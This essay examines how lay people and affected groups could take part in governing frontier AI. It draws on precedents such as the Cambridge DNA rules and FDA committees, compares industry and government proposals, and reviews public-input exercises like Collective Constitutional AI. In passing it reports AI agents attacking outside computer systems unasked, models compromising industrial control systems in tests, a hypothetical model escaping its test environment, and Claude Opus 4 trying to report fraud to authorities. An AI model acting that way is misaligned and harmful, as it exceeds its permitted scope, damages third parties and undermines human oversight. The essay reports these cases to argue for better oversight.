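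The city's rules hindered some scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complaining that the city had forbidden work that the federal rules allowed. Companies, however, came to value the rules. When the biotechnology firm Biogen applied to open a laboratory in 1980, the city reconvened the review board, which found that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old that leaked into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. It also accepted inspections and health monitoring, but resisted a full annual permit review because it wanted to know that the rules would last. By 2024, about 90 communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules.

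Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, and that recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis there or anywhere else. The board can't take much credit for either, because companies also came to be near Harvard and MIT, and places with looser rules were just as safe. Its extra precautions may therefore have been unnecessary. The board also overlooked deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had ignored it.

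Still, the case is good evidence that lay people can handle technical questions. The board declined to consider the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering and instead wrote rules about containment, which a strict division between facts and values would have left to specialists. It had months to learn, access to documents, and the chance to question experts on both sides, and the utility's manager would need much the same.

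### Patients and consumers on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives lay people a smaller part in technical decisions. Its advisory committees consist mostly of specialists, though some include a patient or consumer representative. The committees review the evidence on a drug or device and vote on a recommendation, which the agency may reject.

These seats are weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* notes that some committees have no patient representative and that those who serve don't always have a vote. The Milken Institute's *Comment Letter Optimizing FDA Advisory Committees* (2024) describes all patient representatives as temporary, non-voting members and says the charters of the agency's 33 committees don't define their role. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer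 Interests* reports complaints from consumer groups that many consumer seats are vacant or go to people with ties to industry, universities or patient groups.

There is little evidence that lay members change the outcome, but there is more about members of the public who speak at the meetings. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* summarises a study by Leah Rand and colleagues of 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Patients and their families made up 48 per cent of the speakers, and most speakers wanted the drug approved, though the study doesn't show that they swayed any votes. The findings suggest a problem with open invitations. People waiting for a treatment have a strong reason to attend, while those whom a bad drug would later harm don't yet know that it will harm them. The same is true of most people whom an AI model might harm.

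### Secret evidence

A developer can't publish a record of its model breaking into a power company, because criminals could copy the method. It also has commercial reasons to hide its training techniques from rivals. The withheld evidence may be the most important to the decision. Outsiders need to see it to cast an informed vote, but each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a lay reader may not recognise which detail is dangerous.

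Courts have long faced this problem. Federal grand juries of 16 to 23 ordinary residents hear evidence in private and must keep it secret. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, an American judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary at trial, but only if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. Trial jurors need no security clearance, and they can trust the summary because a judge with no stake in the verdict has compared it with the original.

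An AI developer could use the same approach, with three tiers of access. It would publish a summary of its tests and findings, noting what it had left out and why. Panel members would sign confidentiality agreements and read fuller results in a secure room, with any working instructions for an attack removed. A few members or advisers with security clearance would see everything, confirm that the panel's version was fair, and answer questions. The utility's manager could then learn that the model had taken over three of ten industrial control systems, but not how it had done so.

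Clearance can prevent representatives from consulting the people they represent, a problem British courts encountered with special advocates. These security-cleared lawyers see secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it, and then generally can't discuss the case with that person. Similarly, a cleared representative of the utilities might know that the model exploits a particular pump controller but be unable to ask the manager whether she uses it. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that the government must tell a person under a control order (restrictions on a terrorism suspect) enough about the case to give the advocate effective instructions. An AI panel would need a similar minimum of disclosure to the people it represents. It would also need a say in who gets clearance, or the government could keep its critics out.

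Companies can probably publish more than they would choose to. The FDA handles valuable trade secrets, yet Urfalino and Costa, who studied its committees, report that it posts a transcript of 300 to 500 pages about a month after each meeting. Military secrets may be the hardest to deal with. A panel discussing how fast AI should advance would want to know how close foreign rivals were, and the officials who summarised that intelligence might strongly prefer one answer.

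### Deciding in time

Cambridge took seven months to get from its first moratorium to its ordinance, and it had that time because the riskier experiments were on hold. Even then, Councillor Barbara Ackermann doubted that the city could hold the research back for good, and said scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, recommends Cambridge as a model for AI but concedes in MIT STS Program's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) that the DNA work took place in only a handful of laboratories. An AI developer may replace its best model before a panel has finished studying it, and competitors that the panel doesn't oversee have no reason to wait. After a security breach, someone may have to decide within hours how to respond.

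Software can sort thousands of comments quickly, but Weinberg warns that rushing through them skips the slow thinking that makes deliberation valuable. A standing body is a better way to save time, because its members are already in place and know the basics. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a permanent council chosen by lottery, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing assembly on AI in Britain.

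The Cambridge Biohazards Committee, which still exists under a slightly different name, shows how a standing oversight body can decay. By the spring of 1979, Scheffler writes, it had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything. The city had also accidentally repealed its DNA rules in 1978, which came to light only when Biogen asked about them. The city manager then revived the committee and told it "not to obstruct" the industry. A standing body therefore needs a budget and replacement members during quiet years, and protection from officials who want to attract the industry it regulates.

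For emergencies, the public can set limits in advance. Xiyue (2026) proposes in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly define what officials may do in a crisis, let them act quickly within those limits, and review their conduct afterwards. American stock exchanges already use a simple version of this. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes without anyone having to debate it. A panel might similarly agree beforehand that if a model gets out of its test environment, the developer must suspend it within an hour, preserve the records and get an outside reviewer's approval before restarting it.

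Rules like this depend on the foresight of the people who write them, so a panel could give each limit an expiry date to reduce the risk of it becoming outdated. Someone other than the developer should measure whether a model has exceeded a limit. The developer must also be unable to rewrite the rule alone, the way OpenAI began rewriting its own safety rules in August.

### What lay people can decide

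Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable risk and to reviewing decisions later, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. That seems right, although the example of the Cambridge board suggests that lay people with enough time can also write fairly technical conditions. This division applies to a frontier developer's main decisions roughly as follows.

| Decision | Main obstacle for a lay panel | What the panel could decide |
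|---|---|---|
| Values in a model constitution | Predicting how wording will change a model's behaviour | The values themselves |
| Acceptable risk | Experts disagree about the estimates | The limit, and how strong the evidence must be |
| Pace of the field | Some intelligence about rivals is secret, and foreign developers may ignore the panel | How much delay is worth accepting for more safety |
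| Training or internal use of a model | The work is technical, confidential and continuous | Conditions set beforehand, and later review |
| Release of a particular model | Test results are sensitive and time is short | Conditions set beforehand, and later review |
| Response to an incident | Specialists may have only hours | Limits on emergency action, and later review |

The three objections apply least to the first two decisions, which depend heavily on values, need few secrets and can take months. It is less clear that outsiders can judge how fast the field should move. A panel can weigh earlier cures against a greater chance of catastrophe, but whether a slowdown would work depends on how rivals respond, and specialists disagree about that too.

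The utility's manager has the most at stake and the least time when a model is released. She would do better to take part months earlier, when a panel could require every developer to test its models on industrial control systems and to warn utilities a fixed time before launch. Specialists would then run the tests. If a developer launched a model without the tests, she wouldn't need to understand the model to know that the developer had broken the rule.

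## What have AI company leaders proposed, and whom would they let in?

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman to make major decisions about AI. "No one," Amodei replied. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies, and a few people, making these decisions. He and several of his rivals have since published plans to share that power. Most of these plans would give it to governments, to professional evaluators or to the companies acting together. The water utility's manager would have to rely on one of these groups to look after her interests.

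### From an elected board to an aviation-style regulator

The earliest and boldest offer came in 2016, when Altman told Tad Friend of The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never set up the board. Its *Charter* (2018) says, more vaguely, that the company's primary duty is to humanity and that it will avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

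In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, similar to the one that inspects nuclear plants, to audit the most capable systems and restrict their use. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year. They wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted they didn't yet know how to arrange this.

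In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested three international bodies: a joint research centre, an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects, and a "technical UN" through which many countries could influence how AI was used. His plan would let in governments of countries that have no frontier developer.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that requiring developers to disclose their safety practices was no longer enough. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could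 run the tests. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei confined this power to the four dangers and wanted protection against political favouritism. Under his proposal, the government couldn't stop a model because officials disliked its politics or because it was putting translators out of work. He proposed separate remedies for job losses, including wage insurance and perhaps a basic income. These would compensate translators but give them no influence over the models that took their work.

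In the same essay, Amodei warned that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cited Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example of a check on a company and encouraged the industry to try mechanisms that go further. He also proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That would be valuable to ordinary people, but it would be a right against the state, not against an AI developer.

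### The call to slow down

By September, Amodei had decided that testing wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wanted this because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

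His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, so they could verify its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

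Amodei acknowledged that the middle step has a legal problem. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint promise to build better models more slowly could look like such an agreement. He therefore thought some kinds of coordination would need government support.

He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But none of the three steps creates a place for the public to deliberate or obliges anyone to act on what the public decides.

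*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with the essay within hours and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its direction. The same month, Microsoft invited anyone, including the utility's manager, to comment on the draft code of conduct for its models. But the code covered how models should behave, not whether or when Microsoft should build them.

### A self-regulator modelled on Wall Street's

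On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight of the body, but lost that option when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information. They now hope to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027.

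The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its planners had not specified any enforcement powers by late September. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

FINRA is private, but the law gives it much of its power. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the commission had reviewed the case. An AI authority without a statute could also expel a developer, but the developer could keep training models.

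Funding is another difference. FINRA depends mainly on fees from the more than 3,000 firms it oversees. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, but FINRA could lose one firm and still fund itself. If the AI authority charged its members in the same way, three companies might provide the whole budget, and any of them could threaten its survival by leaving. A levy set by law, or an endowment paid in advance, would make the authority less dependent on its members.

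FINRA also gives outsiders more than the AI plan has so far offered. People from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on its board. A customer who thinks a broker cheated her can make the firm go to arbitration, even if the firm never agreed to it. But these rights mostly protect customers, and the utility's manager isn't a customer of the developer. An AI authority that copied FINRA would still need a separate way for the manager to complain.

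Even with all this law behind it, self-regulation can fail. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that the organisation had received warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud from at least five sources, several years before the fraud collapsed. Part of the trouble was that staff were unsure whether his products fell within their remit. An AI authority could be similarly unsure whether its remit covers a model that a developer uses internally and never releases.

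### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

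Everyone in this chain works for the company, sits on its board or charges it for services. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor would make such warnings harder to ignore, but only if someone other than the executives reads the audit and can act on it.

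Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the voluntary approach a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

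A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of the month and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan reports. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but a company that misses one faces embarrassment rather than a fine.

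### A leaked bill and the November proposals

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

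This was weaker than Amodei's June plan in two important ways. That plan would have had the government authorise and inspect private testers, and let it block a model whose risk was "unacceptable", a much lower standard than imminent catastrophe. Anthropic had a fair reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost its best products that summer to an unpublished Commerce Department order. But a court hearing doesn't require a standard as high as imminent catastrophe, since a judge could just as well decide whether the evidence of unacceptable risk was good enough.

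On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as release, which goes beyond his June plan.

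Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 is a good measure of how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei still rejects a complete halt. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

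On the same day, Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would agree on the limits and prove that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

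Congress has begun to take up some of these ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The utility's manager would gain more from that clause than from anything in the executives' plans, but she could use it only after her pumps had failed. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

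### Who would hold which powers

The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a question that has no clear answer so far.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Who chooses the checker | Place of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | An international authority | The same authority | The same authority | Governments | A worldwide democratic process, still to be invented |
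| Hassabis, 2025 | Many countries together | An international inspectorate | — | Governments | Their governments take part |
| Amodei's plans for US law, June and November 2026 | Congress and a regulator | An agency or private testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government | The government authorises private testers | They vote for Congress |
| Amodei's plan for industry, September 2026 | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Embedded evaluators | Each company | Each company | "A say", with no procedure |
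| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Microsoft | — | Microsoft | — | They can comment |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body founded by three companies | Auditors it certifies | — | The authority decides who qualifies | — |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The signatories, meeting together | Company staff and an outside auditor | Each company | Each company hires its own auditor | None |
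| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Congress | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | — | They vote for Congress |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Developers, by agreement | — | — | — | — |

The choice of auditor may matter as much as the power to stop a model. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the standards are strict. Amodei's June plan reduces this problem because the government could withdraw an evaluator's authorisation. But some of the problem would remain if developers could choose the most lenient authorised evaluator.

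### What "democratic" means to the companies

Company leaders often use the word "democratic". OpenAI titled a June policy blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and Amodei called the middle step of his September plan "Democratic Coordination". They use this and related words for at least four different things.

"Democratic" in "Democratic Coordination" refers to the countries where the companies are based. An agreement on a limit between four chief executives in California would qualify, even if no voter or legislator had heard of it. By November, Amodei was describing the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. This description gives elected officials a much larger role, and his proposals for legislation would give them the final decision.

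Amodei proposed in June that democracies should form a coalition, share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. He wanted the coalition to eventually include the whole world. Until then, people in countries outside it would be affected by its decisions but have no representation in it.

Altman and Brockman lean towards wide access, arguing in their memo that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They are partly right, since access would help the utility's manager check her pumps. But cheap cars gave millions of people freedom to travel, and legislatures still had to set the speed limits. Similarly, a customer who can choose between three models has no influence over a risk that all three developers impose on her.

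Company leaders mean direct participation least often. Altman's idea of an elected board and the worldwide process that OpenAI's founders imagined in 2023 both involve it, but neither came with a design. Microsoft carried out a more modest version by inviting comment.

When company leaders propose binding rules, they mostly mean rule by elected government. That is an ordinary and respectable meaning of democracy, but it differs from giving affected people a say of their own.

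### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The US airline industry is the classic example. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly which routes, admitted no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978.

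Sacks, a venture capitalist, had accused Anthropic of the same strategy in October 2025, and he repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. As VandeHei and Allen report it, he argues that a large developer with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but a small firm that customises many models for businesses can't. If an audit cost $2 million, for example, it would be a minor expense for OpenAI but a fifth of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million.

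A size threshold can answer much of this objection. Amodei's June plan applied only to models above a set amount of computing power, and New York's RAISE Act also exempts smaller developers. But safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. The two replies conflict because exempting small firms protects competition but leaves that danger in place. Covering them would reduce it, but Sacks would then be partly right about the cost.

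The details of Amodei's plan also count against the charge. He wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI regulations. He also thinks a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite on both points. But the bill Anthropic had circulated a few weeks earlier would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic says it drafted the bill badly, which may be true, but legislators should judge the company by the bills it proposes rather than by its essays.

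It is harder to tell whom a slowdown would favour. Rivals catch up if only the leader has to wait, but the leader stays ahead if everyone does. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the November plan, according to Parekh. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to ruin the company, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of anything more.

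Sacks's preferred alternative has the same weakness he sees in Amodei's plan. Six very large companies signed the accord, and they will meet regularly to write the industry's standards. No start-up signed it. If auditors treat those standards as the norm, small firms may have to follow rules that their largest competitors wrote.

Capture can also weaken safety rules from within, as it did at the FAA, the agency Amodei takes as his model. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the rules for delegating such work. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because developers employ so many of the people who understand the models.

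Politicians can misuse a regulator as well. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to an agency that the White House controls. Worry about White House control is reasonable after the Commerce Department's actions in June. But the planned Standards Authority shows how hard independence is to achieve, since a body outside White House control may depend on the companies instead.

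### The public's missing place

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation. But he questions why the head of a company that profits from the race should decide how to slow it, and whether the industry should police itself at all. Sacks would probably share the first doubt, although the two men want very different policies.

Amodei can reply that he is asking Congress to take the decision away from him. Congress hasn't done so yet, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found little enthusiasm for his proposals outside Anthropic. Somebody also has to write a first draft, and developers know things about their models that legislators don't. These are good reasons for developers to make proposals, but poor reasons to negotiate over them mainly with officials and other developers, as happened with the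 accord and the leaked bill.

The language of human control makes the omission easy to miss. Altman and Brockman contrast people with machines when they write that people must remain in control. Burnham draws the same contrast in the principle that humans must always control AI. If six executives kept perfect control of their models, they would satisfy both principles, and the utility's manager would have no more influence than she has now.

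In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite connected this problem to capture, in which a regulator grows too friendly with the industry it oversees. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take a company to court. A captured regulator would then find it harder to overlook a violation, because one of these groups could see it and sue. Companies or officials might win over the groups too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the role.

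Such a role could be added to most of the plans. For instance, an association of water utilities could read the auditor's report under the accord, or question the testers under Amodei's law before the government decided whether to block a model. Company leaders have already accepted that outsiders should see confidential evidence about their models, but so far they have offered that access mainly to evaluators and governments.

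## What changed when AI companies asked the public?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have asked well over 100,000 people for their views on AI through surveys, online votes and discussion groups. This was consultation, because the companies kept the final decision each time. The public's input has changed some of the rules that chatbots follow, but no company has said that it changed a release date, the pace of research or the level of risk the company accepts.

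### Early experiments at OpenAI and Meta

In May 2023, OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" program offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to bind it, "at least for now".

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of the winning teams consulted Americans on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information and questions about wars. Participants wrote opinions online and rated one another's, GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft rules, and experts and the public revised the draft before a final vote. The team could complete the process in two weeks with more than 1,500 people for about $10,000. Between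 75 and 81 per cent of participants supported the finished rules, including at least 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans. After the grants, OpenAI set up a "collective alignment" team to work on public input.

In June 2023, OpenAI also ran a pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tests ways for the public to steer new technology. Participants ranked the AI risks that worried them most. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the ranking would inform both the company's model tests and its "release criteria". That made the pilot the most ambitious of the early exercises. But when OpenAI published release thresholds that December, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it based them on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm and didn't explain what part the public's ranking had played.

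Meta, then called Facebook, had gone much further in 2009, when it promised users a vote on any policy change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if 30 per cent of active users took part. This gave users decision power on paper, but they had no realistic chance of reaching that threshold. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, when about 300 million were needed. Of those who voted, 88 per cent opposed a package of changes that included abolishing the votes, but Facebook went ahead with it.

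Meta's later Community Forums consulted samples of people instead of holding mass votes. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, surveyed participants before and after their discussions, using much the same method as in his 2019 gathering of American voters. The first forum with Stanford, in December 2022, brought together about 6,300 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual worlds. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Most of them thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to behave like a human, or to use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew about it.

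Meta was also writing its actual rules for chatbots in private. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages, approved by Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. The forum's members had probably never seen those passages, which Meta removed after Reuters asked about them.

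### How 1,002 Americans wrote a model constitution

The best documented exercise is one Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. In its announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic conceded that "a small number of AI developers" mostly set the values of AI models, with little chance for the public to contribute. In a 2024 paper also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explain how they let a sample of the public write a constitution for an AI model and then trained a model on it.

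A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it also left out people who pay no attention to AI even though it affects them.

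Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation they saw: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and after voting on 30 statements they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

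The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. The question had become practical by May 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report apparent fraud to the authorities in tests where it had access to email. The public's view would have been useful by then, but the company had dropped the statement.

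Next, the researchers had to decide which of the 275 statements had enough support. A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a small one. Instead, software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. For each statement it estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two:

group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

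Suppose the groups are the same size, and 95 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other agree with a statement. About two-thirds of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.38. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers set the cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

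The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two or three people manually edited each part separately and then settled their differences, which limited any one editor's influence. But every editor belonged to the research team, and no participant approved the final text.

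Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses such a list of principles in two stages. In the first, the model drafts answers, criticises them against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and the developer uses those choices as the reward in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. They kept everything else the same, including the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

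### How the public's model compared

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's standard one. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's mostly listed things to avoid.

The two models were almost equally capable. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 72.4 and 85.2 for the standard model. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, religion and disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but considered the standard model slightly more harmless. That gap was only just statistically significant, at 22 points on the Elo scale, which means that raters would prefer the standard model in about 53 per cent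 of comparisons.

On a set of questions taken from opinion polls, the public model's answers resembled those of real Americans slightly less than the standard model's did, by two or three percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. People apparently want a chatbot to stay out of politics more than they want it to share their views. The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was a hoax, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

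Huang and colleagues also report little polarisation. On the median statement, the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. That is encouraging, but participants voted on statements one at a time, and most people will agree both that a chatbot should be honest and that it should be kind. Nobody asked them which should take priority when an honest answer would hurt. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model and had no direct way to measure whether it followed its constitution.

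When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public constitution project, which encouraged respect for disability rights. That addition is the clearest change to a commercial product to come from any of these exercises, though Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution as a whole. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of short principles with a long essay, on which the public had no vote. The essay, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), lists several Claude models as co-authors and thanks outside reviewers for their feedback.

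Yuval Shany, a scholar of international law, thinks Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's choices more transparent but doubts that it is accessible to the general public, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A commentary in Lawfare raises the question of whether people who examine the constitution will have any "meaningful authority" to amend it; so far, only Anthropic does.

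### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI published the first version of its model constitution, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the revision partly to outside feedback. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports on a more systematic exercise.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could write in their own language. OpenAI showed each person 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where reasonable people might differ, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. This is a better way to find out what people want than asking them to vote on principles, because someone who supports free speech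 in general may still dislike a particular answer.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure is only partly reassuring, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained that model on data about human preferences. OpenAI had also chosen the requests.

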